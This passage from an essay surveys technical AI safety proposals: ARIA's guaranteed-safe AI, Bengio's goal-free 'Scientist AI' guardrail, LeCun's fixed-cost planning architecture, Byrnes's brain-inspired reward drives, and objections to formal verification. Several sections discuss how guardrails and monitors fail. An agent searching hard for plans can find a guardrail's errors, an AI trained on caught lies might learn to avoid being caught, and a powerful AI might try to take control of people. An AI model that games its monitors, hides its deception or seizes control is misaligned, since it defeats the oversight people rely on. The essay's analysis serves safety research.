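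By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. One earlier team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The main toolkit was still being built. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the theory teams should together produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Only some of those teams had finished.

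Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because people can describe software far more exactly than they can describe a household. An earlier American programme put verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. The main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, which AI may reduce. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests. But Ammann points out that people then have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so those need careful human review.

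Secure software would limit the damage that an unfriendly AI could do, but it wouldn't make the AI friendly. Dalrymple seems to have reached a similar view of what is feasible. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he thinks the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best option is to control and limit the harm.

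### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, proposes removing goals from the learned part altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but wouldn't try to bring anything about. It would treat what people write as evidence to explain, instead of learning to imitate it. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

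The system would consider many theories at once. If *T* is a theory and *D* is the data, it would estimate *P*(*T* | *D*), the probability of the theory given the data. As a guardrail for another AI, it would then calculate the risk of a proposed action by averaging over theories:

*P*(harm) = sum over *T* of *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(harm | action, *T*)

Suppose an AI agent wants to add a new chemical to a city's water, and there are three theories about its effects.

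| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical is harmless | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| It occasionally causes harm | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| It reacts badly with old pipes | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The total risk is about 0.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have approved it. But a Scientist AI whose theories left out the old pipes would also have approved it, because it would estimate the risk at about 0.009%.

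The hope is to guarantee that the estimates approach the right probabilities as the network gets more training. Dalrymple and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the method, add that sampling could estimate how far off the network still is. This would help, although a guarantee about unlimited training wouldn't show how wrong today's network is about a rare catastrophe.

A system that doesn't care about outcomes has no reason to deceive anyone, which would remove one of the main worries about trained systems. However, its makers would still have to show that training had produced a pure predictor, and good predictions on the training data aren't enough to show this. Using the predictor as a guardrail for an agent creates another difficulty. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent comes up with 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will get through. An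 agent that searches hard for plans that pass will tend to find the guardrail's mistakes.

### Built-in objectives

Yann LeCun accepts that AI should have goals but wants people to write them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his architecture, in which a learned world model predicts the outcome of each possible series of actions. A separate module gives each predicted outcome a penalty, partly by rules that training can't change. The penalty is high if the outcome leaves the task undone or breaks a guardrail. The system then searches for the actions with the lowest total penalty.

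LeCun's design could avoid some of the weaknesses of current chatbots, whose refusals are learned behavior that further training can gradually remove. Its guardrails apply every time the system plans, and a prompt can't remove them.

A guardrail is weakest where it depends on the learned model. A designer can easily limit the speed of a kitchen robot's arm, because the speed can be read directly from the motors. A rule against moving a knife near a person is harder to write, because the designer has to identify what represents a person in a list of numbers that got their meaning from training. A rule against harming anyone also requires the designer to identify harm in the model's predictions. If the model fails to predict that a child is behind a door, its plan can satisfy the guardrail and still injure the child.

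LeCun's former team at Meta tested planning with a learned world model in V-JEPA 2 (2025). They trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, the system chose a robot arm's movements by predicting their effects. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. This is good evidence that such planning can work without training for each new setting. It is little evidence about safety, because the objective was to match a picture and the team didn't test guardrails against harm. A guardrail would also need much more reliable predictions.

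### Steering something like a brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that LeCun's plan leaves open which fixed costs would make such a system behave well. He studies the same problem in the brain. In his account, a large part of the brain, including the cortex, learns nearly everything it knows during life. A much smaller part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes mostly from the genes and steers the learning with rewards such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Byrnes thinks someone may build an AGI along similar lines, with programmers writing the rewards. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place for people to intervene.

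A reward for sugar is easy to build because the tongue detects sugar, but no comparable sensor detects honesty. The AI would learn its own concept of honesty after the programmers had written the reward function, and that concept would be somewhere in an enormous unlabelled model of the world. The programmers would need a way to attach the reward to it in advance.

Byrnes has considered training small predictors to recognise features of the AI's plans, such as "this involves deceiving someone". People could label thousands of videos in which one character deceives another. But an AI might learn from them to dislike deception by anyone, when its makers wanted it to avoid being deceptive itself. This alarms Byrnes, because a powerful AI that objected to people lying might try to take control of them. People could label the AI's own actions instead, but they would have to let it act first. They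 could punish only the lies they caught, so the AI might learn to avoid getting caught.

Even a predictor that starts out accurate may stop detecting honesty as the AI's concepts change, which was Goertzel's worry about his friendliness node. A monitor might detect when a plan falls outside familiar cases and stop the AI. Byrnes is fairly hopeful about detecting such cases, but less so about what to do next. An AI that stops whenever it is unsure may never do anything useful, and its developers would then be tempted to make it less cautious until it became useful.

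Evolution somehow attached drives to learned concepts in people, and Byrnes is trying to work out how. He proposes two human drives that designers might copy into an AGI. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. By itself, it could lead a powerful AI to put everyone on heroin drips, much like Loosemore's Maverick Nanny. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone you admire approves of you, which Byrnes thinks leads to pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes. He would leave out the matching human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. Like Loosemore, he assumes that people can separate the good drives from the bad, but his account of how the drives work is more specific.

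These drives may not have the same effects in a machine. The AI might feel sympathy for teddy bears, or fail to feel it for people. Wanting approval may also keep humans honest mainly because they can imagine getting caught, and a superintelligence might see no realistic chance of that. Byrnes argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. His optimist replies that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, which isn't a plan to win anyone's approval. His pessimist answers that people do behave badly when they have unchecked power. That objection seems serious to me only to the extent that the machine shares whatever makes people need occasional correction, and nobody knows whether it would.

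### Does the proof apply to the real world?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the main objection to guaranteed safe AI. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. People can model a chip very accurately, but they have no comparably accurate model of a human body or a society, where the most feared harms would happen. They would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even perfect physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

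Learning the model from data doesn't remove the problem, because people then have to trust a trained network again, only in a different place. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that shows what this costs. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, then a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

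(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Suppose *ε* is one in a million for each half second of the truck's work. An eight-hour day has 57,600 half seconds, so the guarantee for a day is about 94%. Over 250 working days it falls almost to zero. The truck would probably do much better than this, since most errors in the model wouldn't cause a crash, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. The proof was also supposed to improve on test records, yet it needs one to establish *ε*. By the rule of three, showing that *ε* is below one in a million takes three million error-free steps, or about 52 working days, in conditions like those the truck will face later.

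Supporters of the approach reply that a model needn't be exact if it errs on the safe side. The truck's designers could assume that the brakes slow it by only 1 m/s each second, perhaps the worst they expect on a wet floor. The truck would then allow 8 m to stop from 4 m/s instead of 4 m. The designers needn't predict what people will do either. If they assume that a person might walk towards the truck at up to 2 m/s, the person could cover another 8 m in the four seconds it takes to stop, so a truck moving at 4 m/s must keep 16 m away. This distance covers every path a person could walk, but doesn't allow for running. Such margins make the truck slower, and in a crowded warehouse it might hardly move.

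This is a good reply for bounded jobs, and it explains why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest early projects such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser can check each order against a fixed list, and a proof can show that it never makes anything on the list. But proving that it never makes anything dangerous would require a model of how every possible sequence affects living things.

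Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies for more general systems. The first is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world that is predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out all the harmful ones, and people may not be able to read the AI's own model. The second reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. This is a real advantage over a chatbot whose developers can't list what its good behaviour depends on, though the written assumptions may still be wrong. For an AI that deals freely with people, the model would have to cover human behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a highly accurate model of that would itself amount to an AGI.
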